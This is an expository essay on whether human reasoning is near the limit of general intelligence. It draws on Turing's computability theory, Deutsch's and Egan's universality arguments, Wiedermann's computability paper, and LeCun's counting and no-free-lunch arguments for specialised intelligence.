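# Is human intelligence near the maximum for general reasoning? Humans as limited universal computers

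## What "near the maximum" could mean, and what a universal computer is

People disagree about how far reasoning could improve beyond the human level. On one view, humans crossed a threshold, as a computer does once people can program it for any task, and a greater mind could only be faster or better informed. On the opposing view, human abstract reasoning is slow, shallow and unreliable, because evolution stopped far short of what is possible. The disagreement affects what to expect of a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field of thought. It might reason as humans do, but much faster, or it might have ideas that no human could follow.

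A mind could be near the maximum in several senses. Reach is the set of problems a mind could ever solve, or of explanations it could ever understand. A ten-year-old who has learned long division can divide whole numbers of any size, given enough paper and time. Learning efficiency is how much new skill or knowledge a mind gains from a given amount of experience. A teenager who drives safely after twenty lessons has learned more efficiently than one who needs sixty. Performance is how well a mind does on a task within a fixed time and with fixed resources, as when a cashier has to total a basket of shopping in her head while a queue waits.

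A mind can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A pocket calculator does sums better than a cashier, but it can't do anything else and doesn't improve with practice. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes the reverse case. An imagined contestant is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. This is poor performance, but anyone who knows the method for addition could in time get this sum right, and every longer one too. Learning efficiency is also separate from the other two, because a mind might draw every possible lesson from its experience and still be slow or have a small working memory (the few items a person can hold and relate to one another at once). So it is consistent to believe both that humans are at the limit of reach and that machines will one day think a million times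 faster than humans.

The central idea behind the claim about reach comes from the theory of computation, which began with a description of a person doing calculations.

### The clerk with paper and rules

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person whose job was to do numerical calculation by rote. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research (*The Church-Turing Thesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Turing set out in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to find every process that such a person could use to calculate a number.

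Turing began by simplifying the clerk's job. The clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, and a single long strip of squares works as well as a page. He can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them figure by figure. The clerk also has only a finite number of "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that he would confuse them. His state of mind and the symbols he is looking at determine what he does next. In a single step he changes one symbol or shifts his attention to a nearby square, and his state of mind may also change.

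Turing also gave a version of the argument that doesn't assume a finite number of mental states, which looks like a bold assumption about psychology. In this version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets all about the work. He can still finish if he leaves a note each time explaining how to go on. The note replaces his state of mind. Somebody else could continue from the note just as well, which suggests that the clerk's own memory matters little to what he can eventually compute.

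Turing wrote at the start of his 1936 paper that the limits of human memory justified his definitions. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* raises a difficulty. If the tape is the machine's memory, it ought to stand for human memory, but it is the only part of the machine with no limit. The natural answer is that the tape stands for the clerk's paper, while the machine's finite number of states and the small part of the tape it can scan at once reflect his limited memory. Turing's 1950 paper fits this reading, since it matches a computer's store to the human computer's paper and adds only that some of the store would correspond to his memory in so far as he did sums in his head.

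### A rule table at work

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that models this clerk's procedure. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. At each step, the machine is in one of its states and reads one square of the tape. The state and the symbol on that square determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies what to write there, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, which requires only two rules. In state 1, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1.

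*Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a table for a machine that adds two numbers. Each number is represented by a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number itself, so 0 is "1" and 1 is "11". A single 0 separates the two numbers on the tape.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
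| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | leave the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | leave the 0, move right, go to state 4 | leave the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts in state 1 on the leftmost square of a tape that reads 11011. It replaces that 1 with a 0 and moves right. In state 2 it passes over the next 1 and changes the 0 in the gap to a 1, so the tape reads 01111. In state 3 it moves left across the 1s until it reaches the 0 at the beginning, then turns around. In state 4 it erases one more 1 and stops. The tape now reads 00111, and three 1s are the notation for 2.

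The whole run takes eight steps. Adding 3 and 4 takes twelve steps and uses the same four rows. Larger numbers need more tape and more steps, but no new rules. A person could follow the table perfectly without realising that it adds numbers.

### One machine for every table

The adding machine can only add. Turing's larger result was that a single machine can do the work of any other, if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape.

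To do this, Turing had to turn rules into symbols. He wrote each state as a D followed by some number of As, and each symbol as a D followed by some number of Cs, with D alone for a blank. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, write 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311. His full four-state table for printing 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes a single 47-digit number.

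The universal machine keeps this coded table on one stretch of its tape. On another it keeps a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, current square and state. It reads the latest state and symbol from the record, then compares them with each rule in the coded table until it finds a match. It marks what that rule prescribes, uses it to write the next entry in the record, and starts again. All this takes only finding, comparing, copying and erasing, and Turing built a small table for each. Princeton University's *Universality* gives "interpreter" as the modern word for such a machine and describes a program as a sequence of symbols like any other data.

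A universal computer, or Turing-complete system, is therefore a machine that one can program to carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Such a machine can be simple. According to the Princeton page, Marvin Minsky found one in 1962 with seven states and four symbols. People describe universality as a threshold because a machine below it can do only one job or a handful, while extra machinery above it adds speed and convenience but doesn't expand what the machine could eventually compute. Turing concluded in 1950 that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing process. His example of an old design was the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed. Turing estimated that it would have run about 100 times slower than the computer then working at Manchester.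 Given enough storage, both machines could compute the same things.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. If the thesis is right, no cleverer design could carry out an effective method that a Turing machine can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A human being must be able to follow them with only paper and pencil, and without needing insight, intuition or ingenuity.

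Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because one side of it is an informal idea, but the evidence for it is strong. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church independently reached a definition based on repeated substitution in formulas. It looks nothing like Turing's but picks out the same functions. Later definitions have done the same, and no accepted counterexample has appeared. Kurt Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in 1935, and seems to have been convinced only when he saw Turing's analysis of the clerk. The mathematician Emil Post was more cautious and called the identification a working hypothesis that needed continual verification.

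A universal computer cannot solve every problem. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every machine and every input, whether that machine will eventually stop. If one could, it could be used to build a second machine that, given the description of any machine, stops exactly when that machine would run for ever on its own description. Given its own description, the second machine would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, this limit applies to any mind that works by effective methods, however advanced it is.

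The thesis is also restricted to work that demands no insight, which matters a good deal for arguments about human reach. It supports the claim that a person can in principle carry out any computation, but leaves open whether inventing an explanation is itself a computation, and whether someone who has executed every step of an argument thereby understands it.

### What finite memory changes

No brain or laptop has an unlimited tape. A machine with fixed memory is strictly a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed number of possible states. Turing's example in 1950 was a wheel that clicks round through three positions. A finite-state machine cannot count past some fixed number, and if it follows fixed rules and gets no new input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

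That number can be very large. Turing imagined a clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits, and calculated that the sheets could hold 10^150,000 different arrangements of digits. O'Reilly's *Computer Science* says that a finite-state model of a computer with one gigabyte of memory would need more than 2^1,000,000,000 states.

Read literally, the definition excludes humans. On a personal website, niplav's first reaction is that people lack the infinite memory and so are only finite-state machines. A contributor to *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is wrong to call any physical computer Turing-complete, because nobody can buy unlimited tape, and no program for the 6502, an early microprocessor, can solve a problem that needs more than 64 kibibytes of memory. This is correct under the definition,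 but it applies equally to every laptop and to any superintelligence that anyone could build, so it gives no reason to rank humans below them.

*The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a personal computer can mimic any Turing machine until its memory runs out. Its rules are already general enough, so adding memory lets it compute more without new rules. Similarly, Turing's clerk is a finite-state machine when he works only in his head, but paper makes him an approximate universal computer, and each extra sheet extends what he can compute without any change in him. A limited universal computer is a system like this, with the basic operations of a universal computer but with finite memory, finite time and a rate of error. Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company Google DeepMind, seems to have something similar in mind when he describes human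 brains as "approximate Turing Machines", as quoted in vinidlidoo's *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*.

How much human limits matter in practice is harder to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. No one could compute those. Other tasks may be possible for a person in principle but take longer than a lifetime, or than a civilisation lasts. A big enough gap in performance therefore has the same practical effect as a gap in what can be computed at all, so much depends on how fast and accurately people actually follow rules.

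### Five positions

The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch hold that humans can already understand anything that any mind can understand. Deutsch calls such a being a universal explainer. Others deny that human intelligence is general and regard it as a collection of specialised abilities. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that humans already learn almost as efficiently as anything could. Others think that evolution stopped far short of the maximum and that much better reasoners than humans are possible. Some philosophers think that humans cannot grasp certain truths because of how our minds are constituted, a limit called cognitive closure.

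## The view that humans can understand anything a mind can understand

Greg Egan argued in an interview for the science-fiction magazine *Aurealis* that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He was answering a question about how science has undermined human self-importance since Copernicus, and he thought the threshold limited how far science could demote humans. The philosopher who interviewed him posted part of the answer online as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009).

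He explained this with two of his own computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. He said the Amiga could do anything the iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so a gigabyte would fill about 1,200 of them. Swapping them would be tedious, but the Amiga would need no new abilities. Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds. Other beings might think faster or know more facts, but they would use the same general-purpose tools. He thought that if we met billion-year-old aliens, we could understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

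One reader, wsinda, objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. But Egan's condition was mastery of abstract reasoning, which neurons alone don't guarantee, just as transistors alone don't make a pocket calculator universal. A ten-year-old can follow an arbitrary table of rules, which no earthworm can do. The weak point in Egan's argument is that his comparison works for calculation, but he also needs it to work for understanding, and he said only that he suspected it does.

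### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, has argued for the same conclusion. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that claiming our brains lack something no machine could supply amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, and he compares this claim to belief in the supernatural.

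In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why artificial minds would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software. On hardware, he said that brains are Turing-complete, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run. Because of those limits, there are many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, that we couldn't solve within the age of the universe. But if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

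Rees could reply that the aliens have special hardware for certain concepts, so more speed and memory wouldn't help us. Deutsch answers that any part of a brain, even one responsible for love or mathematical insight, affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. A person born without that part could have the device fitted, and would then feel the love or have the insight.

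If the workings of the brain are computable, this argument shows that a human could understand what the aliens understand with the right implant, but not that she could without one. The argument also applies to other species. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human mind. Apes have far less memory than humans, but he pointed out that people don't use all of theirs at once. If upgrades like this count, Rees's chimpanzee can understand quantum theory too, and the argument doesn't set humans apart.

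*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake, because Turing-complete computers aren't all equally capable in practice. Patel also doubted that people could expand their brains so easily. Egan's version avoids this problem because it requires only a notebook, so it is a better guide to what humans can understand as they are now.

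### From computing to explaining

Turing's computational universality concerns which programs a machine can run. Deutsch claims that humans also have explanatory universality, the ability to create and understand any explanation that any being can create. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter with a story about the goddess Persephone, who had to spend part of each year in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, and nobody can drop that implication and keep the explanation. Theories of this kind extrapolate remarkably well and sometimes predict things that nobody has ever observed, as Elton wrote in *Applying Deutsch’s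 concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020).

Some people who share Deutsch's view think the second kind of universality follows from the first. According to *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admiring essay, it "falls out of" the Church–Turing thesis.

Computational universality is not enough to show that humans can understand anything a mind can understand. A new laptop is computationally universal, but it doesn't create explanations. Demis Hassabis's phrase "approximate Turing Machines" likewise describes only what brains can compute. Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, since he thinks that an ape's brain could run a human mind but that apes don't create explanations. He attributes the difference to software. If every mind is a program, computational universality implies that a human brain with enough time and memory could run any other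 mind's program. It doesn't imply that the program a human brain already runs could reach every explanation by itself, or that a person who simulated a greater mind would understand its thoughts.

Another of Egan's readers, who signed as D, gave the example of two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same hardware, Rybka plays about 400 Elo points better, which means it would score on average roughly ten of every eleven points against Chessmaster. This is a difference in performance, because with unlimited time either program could follow every line of play to its end. A similar exhaustive search may be possible for explanations. A very patient person could write out every possible text in order of length, and would eventually write down any explanation that fits into words. She would still have to recognise it as the right one, and the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that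 she could.

Much therefore depends on the software half of Deutsch's argument. He told Patel that claims about permanent limits are bad explanations because people could make them about anything. Someone could claim, for example, that a robot programmed with a few minutes of conversation had just replaced Patel. Deutsch wants a reason why something is impossible, like the reasons mathematicians have for undecidable propositions. In his view, even undecidability wouldn't put the laws of physics beyond us. If a law contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists would write it as f(x), give up some predictions and keep studying the function's properties.

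This is a good reason to keep working on problems that look hopeless, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of minds. Deutsch's argument conflates "nobody can explain this" with "humans can't explain this". If aliens understood something that no human could, it would still have a natural explanation. The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that consciousness may be beyond us in this way. A chimpanzee who could argue might have used Deutsch's reasoning to prove that nothing was beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch could answer that such a chimpanzee would already be a universal explainer, but this assumes that the ability to explain is all or nothing.

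Deutsch is more cautious on this point in his book. He allows that there could be several levels of universality, says that he knows of no plausible argument for them, and assumes only tentatively that humans made the whole jump at once. Numerals show how a jump to universality can still leave something out. With ten digits, people can write any whole number, which they can't do with a fixed set of Roman letters. But a notation for whole numbers can't express a half or the square root of two. People later extended the notation to cover both, and Deutsch could say that this ability to extend our own tools is what he means by universality. That ability is his best evidence, but past extensions don't prove that people will always be able to make the next one.

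Deutsch told Patel that his view was a philosophical theory and that no experiment could prove it wrong. This has worried others interested in his ideas. *Episode 87* of a podcast about those ideas took up a listener's question about whether people's failure to understand large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, refutes the idea of universal explainers. It probably doesn't, because people may still come to understand them. But the same reply could be made about anything else people don't yet understand, so the theory has to be judged on its arguments.

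### Power and efficiency

Another argument for the threshold compares whole civilisations. One mind is more powerful than another if it can learn to solve real problems that the other could not solve in any finite time. It is more efficient if it solves the same problems in less time or with less effort. By these definitions, Egan's iMac is more efficient than his Amiga but no more powerful, provided the Amiga has enough disks.

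Human civilisation has built aeroplanes and rockets and can send messages around the world. Chimpanzees would never do any of this, however long they had, unless they evolved into something cleverer. People who believe in the threshold can't think of anything useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation couldn't manage before the end of the universe. They expect a superintelligence to have a larger working memory and better recall, to become expert in a huge number of fields at once and to follow many lines of thought in parallel. It might quickly finish work that would take human scientists centuries. They regard all of these as gains in efficiency, and conclude that there is no gap above humans like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

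The lack of examples is not very strong evidence. It would be stronger if we couldn't describe the problems that were beyond us, but mathematics and physics have many problems that we can describe and nobody has solved. Nobody knows which of these humans will eventually solve.

Efficiency and power are also hard to separate. Harald Striepe, another of Egan's readers, argued that understanding a complex relationship requires holding enough of it in mind at once. Egan's notebook helps if every idea breaks down into pieces small enough for a person to work through one at a time. If some ideas can't be broken down this way, a being with a larger working memory could have thoughts that we couldn't, so a difference in the amount of memory would also be a difference in power.

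On one view, a chimpanzee's brain is a general learner much like ours, limited by a short life, a small working memory, and how little anyone is willing to spend on teaching it mathematics. Humans are also far more sociable, which lets each generation build on what the last one knew. If that is right, differences of degree were enough to separate a species that builds rockets from one that doesn't, and further differences might produce another such gap. The civilisation argument works only if humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. Most of its supporters have an intuition that they do, but the argument itself doesn't establish it.

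### A formal argument about computability

In *A computability argument against superintelligence*, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann (2012) uses mathematics to reach a conclusion close to Egan's. He defines "superintelligence" as any intelligence above the human level, and asks whether growing computing power could ever achieve it.

A mind of fixed size is a finite-state machine. To allow for learning and evolution, Wiedermann models a developing mind as an endless series of such machines, each of which keeps some of the states of the one before. Such a series has the same power as a Turing machine that receives "advice". Advice is a string of outside information that depends only on how much input the machine has read so far, and it need not be computable.

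With the right advice, a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary Turing machine can solve. The advice identifies the machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping. To find out whether another machine of that size ever stops, the advised machine runs the longest-running one to its end, counts the steps, and then runs the other for the same number of steps. If the other hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

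Longer advice makes more problems solvable, so there is an infinite hierarchy of minds, with infinitely many levels above the human one. Taken alone, this counts against a threshold with nothing above it. But nobody knows how to get the advice, and faster hardware can't replace it, because the longest time a machine of a given size can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of that size. Wiedermann mentions a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps and a six-state machine that runs for more than 10^2879. He concludes that artificial minds will face the same limits of computability as we do, though they may solve the problems within those limits much faster and more reliably.

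Wiedermann also proposes, as a thesis, that the upper limit of human-level intelligence is a class of problems called Σ₂, which is one step harder than the halting problem. One problem in this class is deciding whether a given machine stops on only finitely many inputs. He supports the thesis partly with the mathematician Roger Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide questions of this type, but he doesn't show that people come anywhere near the limit. The paper therefore gives Egan some support on computation, where the Church–Turing thesis already favoured him, and very little on explanation.

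### People who never learn quantum physics

Anyone who believes that humans have crossed a threshold should be able to say which humans have crossed it. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level. By Patel's account, these people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing or create the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, an early quantum algorithm that Deutsch helped invent.

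Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage so severe that they fall below the threshold. But he said that if the figure is 24% of the population, the cause is "definitely" software, by which he meant what people know and want, and any inborn ideas they can later change. His example was Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. A person who thinks mainly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much more than a language before quantum computing made sense to her, but Deutsch said she could learn it.

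The 24% figure doesn't settle the matter as he supposes, because hardware could vary smoothly across the population, like height. A quarter of people could then find abstract work very hard without having anything wrong with them.

Patel's main evidence against the software theory was that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as between one person's scores on two different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that perhaps they unknowingly respond to something in the child's appearance, which identical twins share. Patel thought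 the hardware theory was simpler. He has a point by Deutsch's own standard that good explanations are hard to vary, because an unknown trait that affects unknown behaviour is very easy to vary. Deutsch did say that neither theory had much of an explanation.

The twin evidence weakens the case for universality less than this exchange suggests. IQ tests measure performance, and two people could inherit very different speeds of thought and still be able to understand the same things eventually, just as the Amiga and the iMac can run the same programs. The evidence is a bigger problem for stronger claims. According to *Episode 54* of the podcast, Hall believes that explanatory universality implies "equal intellectual capacity". That follows only if "capacity" means just the range of things a person can eventually understand.

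It is harder to say where the line for universality falls. If someone with an IQ of 70 is below it, critics ask whether someone with 80 or 90 is above it, and why ten more points should make a person universal when the next ten only make them faster. One answer is that a damaged brain proves nothing about brains in general, just as a broken laptop doesn't prove that laptops aren't universal computers. Defenders also expect the line to be near the bottom of the human range, because if it were much lower, some earlier species would have crossed it and started accumulating knowledge before we did.

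The laptop reply works for people with serious brain damage. It doesn't work for the many healthy adults who never learn quantum physics, because nobody would call a product universal if most of the units were broken. Defenders have to say that these adults could learn it under better conditions. They imagine someone who devotes their life to understanding one theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao, with every need provided for and experts always on hand. Many people who now seem to have no chance would plausibly succeed. But nobody has run this experiment, and it would test only whether people can understand explanations. A universal explainer can also create them, and following a proof after thirty years of teaching doesn't show that a person could have found it.

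Patel had already attacked the theory in an essay, *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, published two weeks before the interview came out. He argued that it "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In the interview, he described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen anyone do it that way. This looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch attributed this to an elaborate program in the cat's genes, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen before. He contrasted this with telling a scary story around a campfire, which he regards as creative in the same way as forming an explanation. He may be right about the cat, but if every clever thing an animal does counts as inherited programming, no behaviour short of language could show that creativity comes in degrees.

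Patel's alternative, which *Episode 54* calls the "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", also has problems, as he admits. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) describes one difficulty for any explanation based on brain size. Artificial neural networks improve slowly as they grow, roughly with the logarithm of their size. Healthy human brains vary in neuron count by less than a factor of two, so if they follow the same pattern, people should be almost equally intelligent, and they don't seem to be. Much of the difference between people may therefore lie in how efficiently they learn. That would contradict Hall's claim of equal capacity, but not Deutsch's claim that a slow learner could eventually understand whatever a fast one does.

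## The view that human intelligence is specialised, not general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He accepts, as Egan and Deutsch do, that a brain can in theory compute anything a Turing machine can. But he thinks we can infer little from this about what people can learn and do in practice. In his view, evolution adapted us to the problems our ancestors faced, and we overlook other problems because we can't imagine them.

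LeCun has held this view for years. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with LeCun's remark that "human intelligence is nowhere near general". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* includes part of a February 2025 talk in Paris in which LeCun called the term a misnomer because human intelligence isn't general.

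### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, shortly before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thought people used the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is specialised. Computers easily beat us at chess, for example, because we lack the memory to search through enough lines of play. LeCun said we don't notice our limits because we are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we can't imagine (quoted in Mark Sullivan, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

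Demis Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought this was true of both human brains and today's large AI models, and called them "approximate Turing Machines". He responded to the chess example by arguing that, although the world's best player may make mistakes, people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

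Elon Musk posted "Demis is right". LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computations when time and memory are limited, and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

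By this point Hassabis and LeCun agreed on most of the facts. Hassabis was talking about what a brain could compute in principle, and LeCun mainly about performance and learning efficiency. But LeCun's remark about functions seems to limit what a brain could ever compute.

### Counting functions

The remark rests on a counting argument. Suppose three switches control a lamp. They have 2^3 = 8 possible settings, and a rule for the lamp specifies whether it is on or off in each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each rule is a yes-or-no function of three binary inputs, and for n inputs there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, which allows 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits.

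LeCun applies this to vision. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, a task such as recognising a face is a yes-or-no function of a million inputs. Those inputs can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, so there are about 2^(10^301,030) possible functions of this kind.

LeCun assumes the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits to describe each one. This makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways to set up a brain. Even if each setup computed a different function, the brain could compute almost none of the functions on the list, because the exponent in the number of setups has 16 digits and the exponent in the number of functions has about 300,000.

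Better figures for the brain hardly change this. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Researchers quoted in the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* distinguished about 26 sizes of synapse, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Together these estimates give less than half of LeCun's total. But a full description would also record which of the brain's 10^11 neurons each synapse leads to, which would take about 37 more bits per synapse.

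These differences have little effect on how many inputs a system could handle if it needed a separate setting for every possible function. For n inputs, it would need at least 2^n bits. LeCun's figure for the brain is enough for 51 inputs, the lower estimates allow 49 or 50, and adding the wiring to LeCun's figure raises it to 52. A brain could therefore have a setting for every rule about a seven-by-seven black-and-white picture, which has 49 inputs, but not for every rule about an eight-by-eight one, which has 64.

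No physical system, including a superintelligence, would do much better than a person on LeCun's test. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could store an arbitrary yes-or-no function of at most 265 binary inputs, enough for a black-and-white picture of sixteen by sixteen pixels. LeCun could accept this, since he thinks that nothing has general intelligence. But if every physical system fails the test, then failing it is no evidence that humans are far below what is possible.

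Most of the functions he counts also have no structure to learn. "The lamp is on if at least two switches are up" is a short description of one rule for three switches. With ten switches, the full table for a rule is a list of 1,024 answers. In any given language, fewer than one in a thousand of these rules has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table, because there are too few short descriptions. The rest are effectively random lists. To use one, a mind would have to store the whole list, because it couldn't work out the rest from a part. Humans lose very little by being unable to learn these rules.

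### The no-free-lunch theorem

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, supports his view with the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a version of the theorem in 1997, which states that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across all possible problems. A similar result holds for learning from examples.

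Suppose only two switches control the lamp. They have four settings, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees whether the lamp is on in three of the settings and has to predict the fourth. Say the lamp was off when both switches were down and when either one was up by itself. Two rules fit these observations, one in which the lamp comes on when both switches are up and one in which it never comes on. If one learner predicts that the lamp will stay off and another predicts that it will come on, each is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

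The same thing happens with all eight possible sets of observations, so every method of prediction is right for exactly 8 of the 16 rules, whether the learner studies the evidence carefully or always bets against it.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing from many algorithms. This doesn't work, because a procedure for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm. A learner who switched between the two guesses above, depending on what she had seen, would still be right for 8 rules out of 16.

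The theorem matters much less once some rules are more likely than others. Somebody who installs a lamp usually wants it to come on, so a visitor who has tried three settings has good reason to expect the fourth to work. François Chollet makes this point about the universe as a whole, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, and its problems are a very unusual selection.

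Yampolskiy also quotes work by the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues on why neural networks succeed. They argue that physics favours exceptionally simple patterns, partly because of symmetry and because things mostly affect what is near them. The Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, similarly argues that the world is learnable because of "sparse compositionality" (roughly, that complicated functions are built from simple parts). A mind that specialises in simple, local patterns would do badly on most of the functions LeCun counts, but it could do well on nearly every problem that anyone meets. If humans are specialised in this way, they could still be about as general as a mind in our universe needs to be.

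Hassabis's claim still fails if one takes "anything computable" literally. Suppose a learner follows a fixed procedure to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A programmer with a copy of the procedure could run it and, at every step, write down the digit it didn't predict. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however long it watches. The programmer has to design the sequence for that particular learner but could do the same for any other, so this is no more a limit on humans than on machines.

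Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. This argument is separate from the theorem. It assumes that each task needs its own share, but somebody who learns arithmetic can use it in both accounting and carpentry. The researchers acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can also make a system worse at each of them. The net effect depends on the tasks.

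### What remains of LeCun's point

LeCun has a better example, which Yampolskiy also quotes. In this thought experiment, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres into a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to others nearby. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

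Nobody has done this experiment, but his prediction is plausible, and neither objection to the counting argument applies to it. The shuffled signals have as much structure as the original ones. An artificial neural network with no built-in assumptions about which inputs are neighbours would learn equally well from either, though it would probably need more examples than a network designed for ordinary images. The brain's wiring helps us with the scenes we normally see, but it would make us bad at learning from others that contain the same information.

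This limit on learning efficiency doesn't imply that the problem is outside human reach. An engineer could record the signals, notice which fibres tend to change together, work out from this which ones were originally neighbours, and build a device to put them back in order. Her visual system couldn't have learned to do this, but she could do it by reasoning. This is the strength of Hassabis's reply about inventing chess and aeroplanes. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as something many animals do better than people, but people have built sonar.

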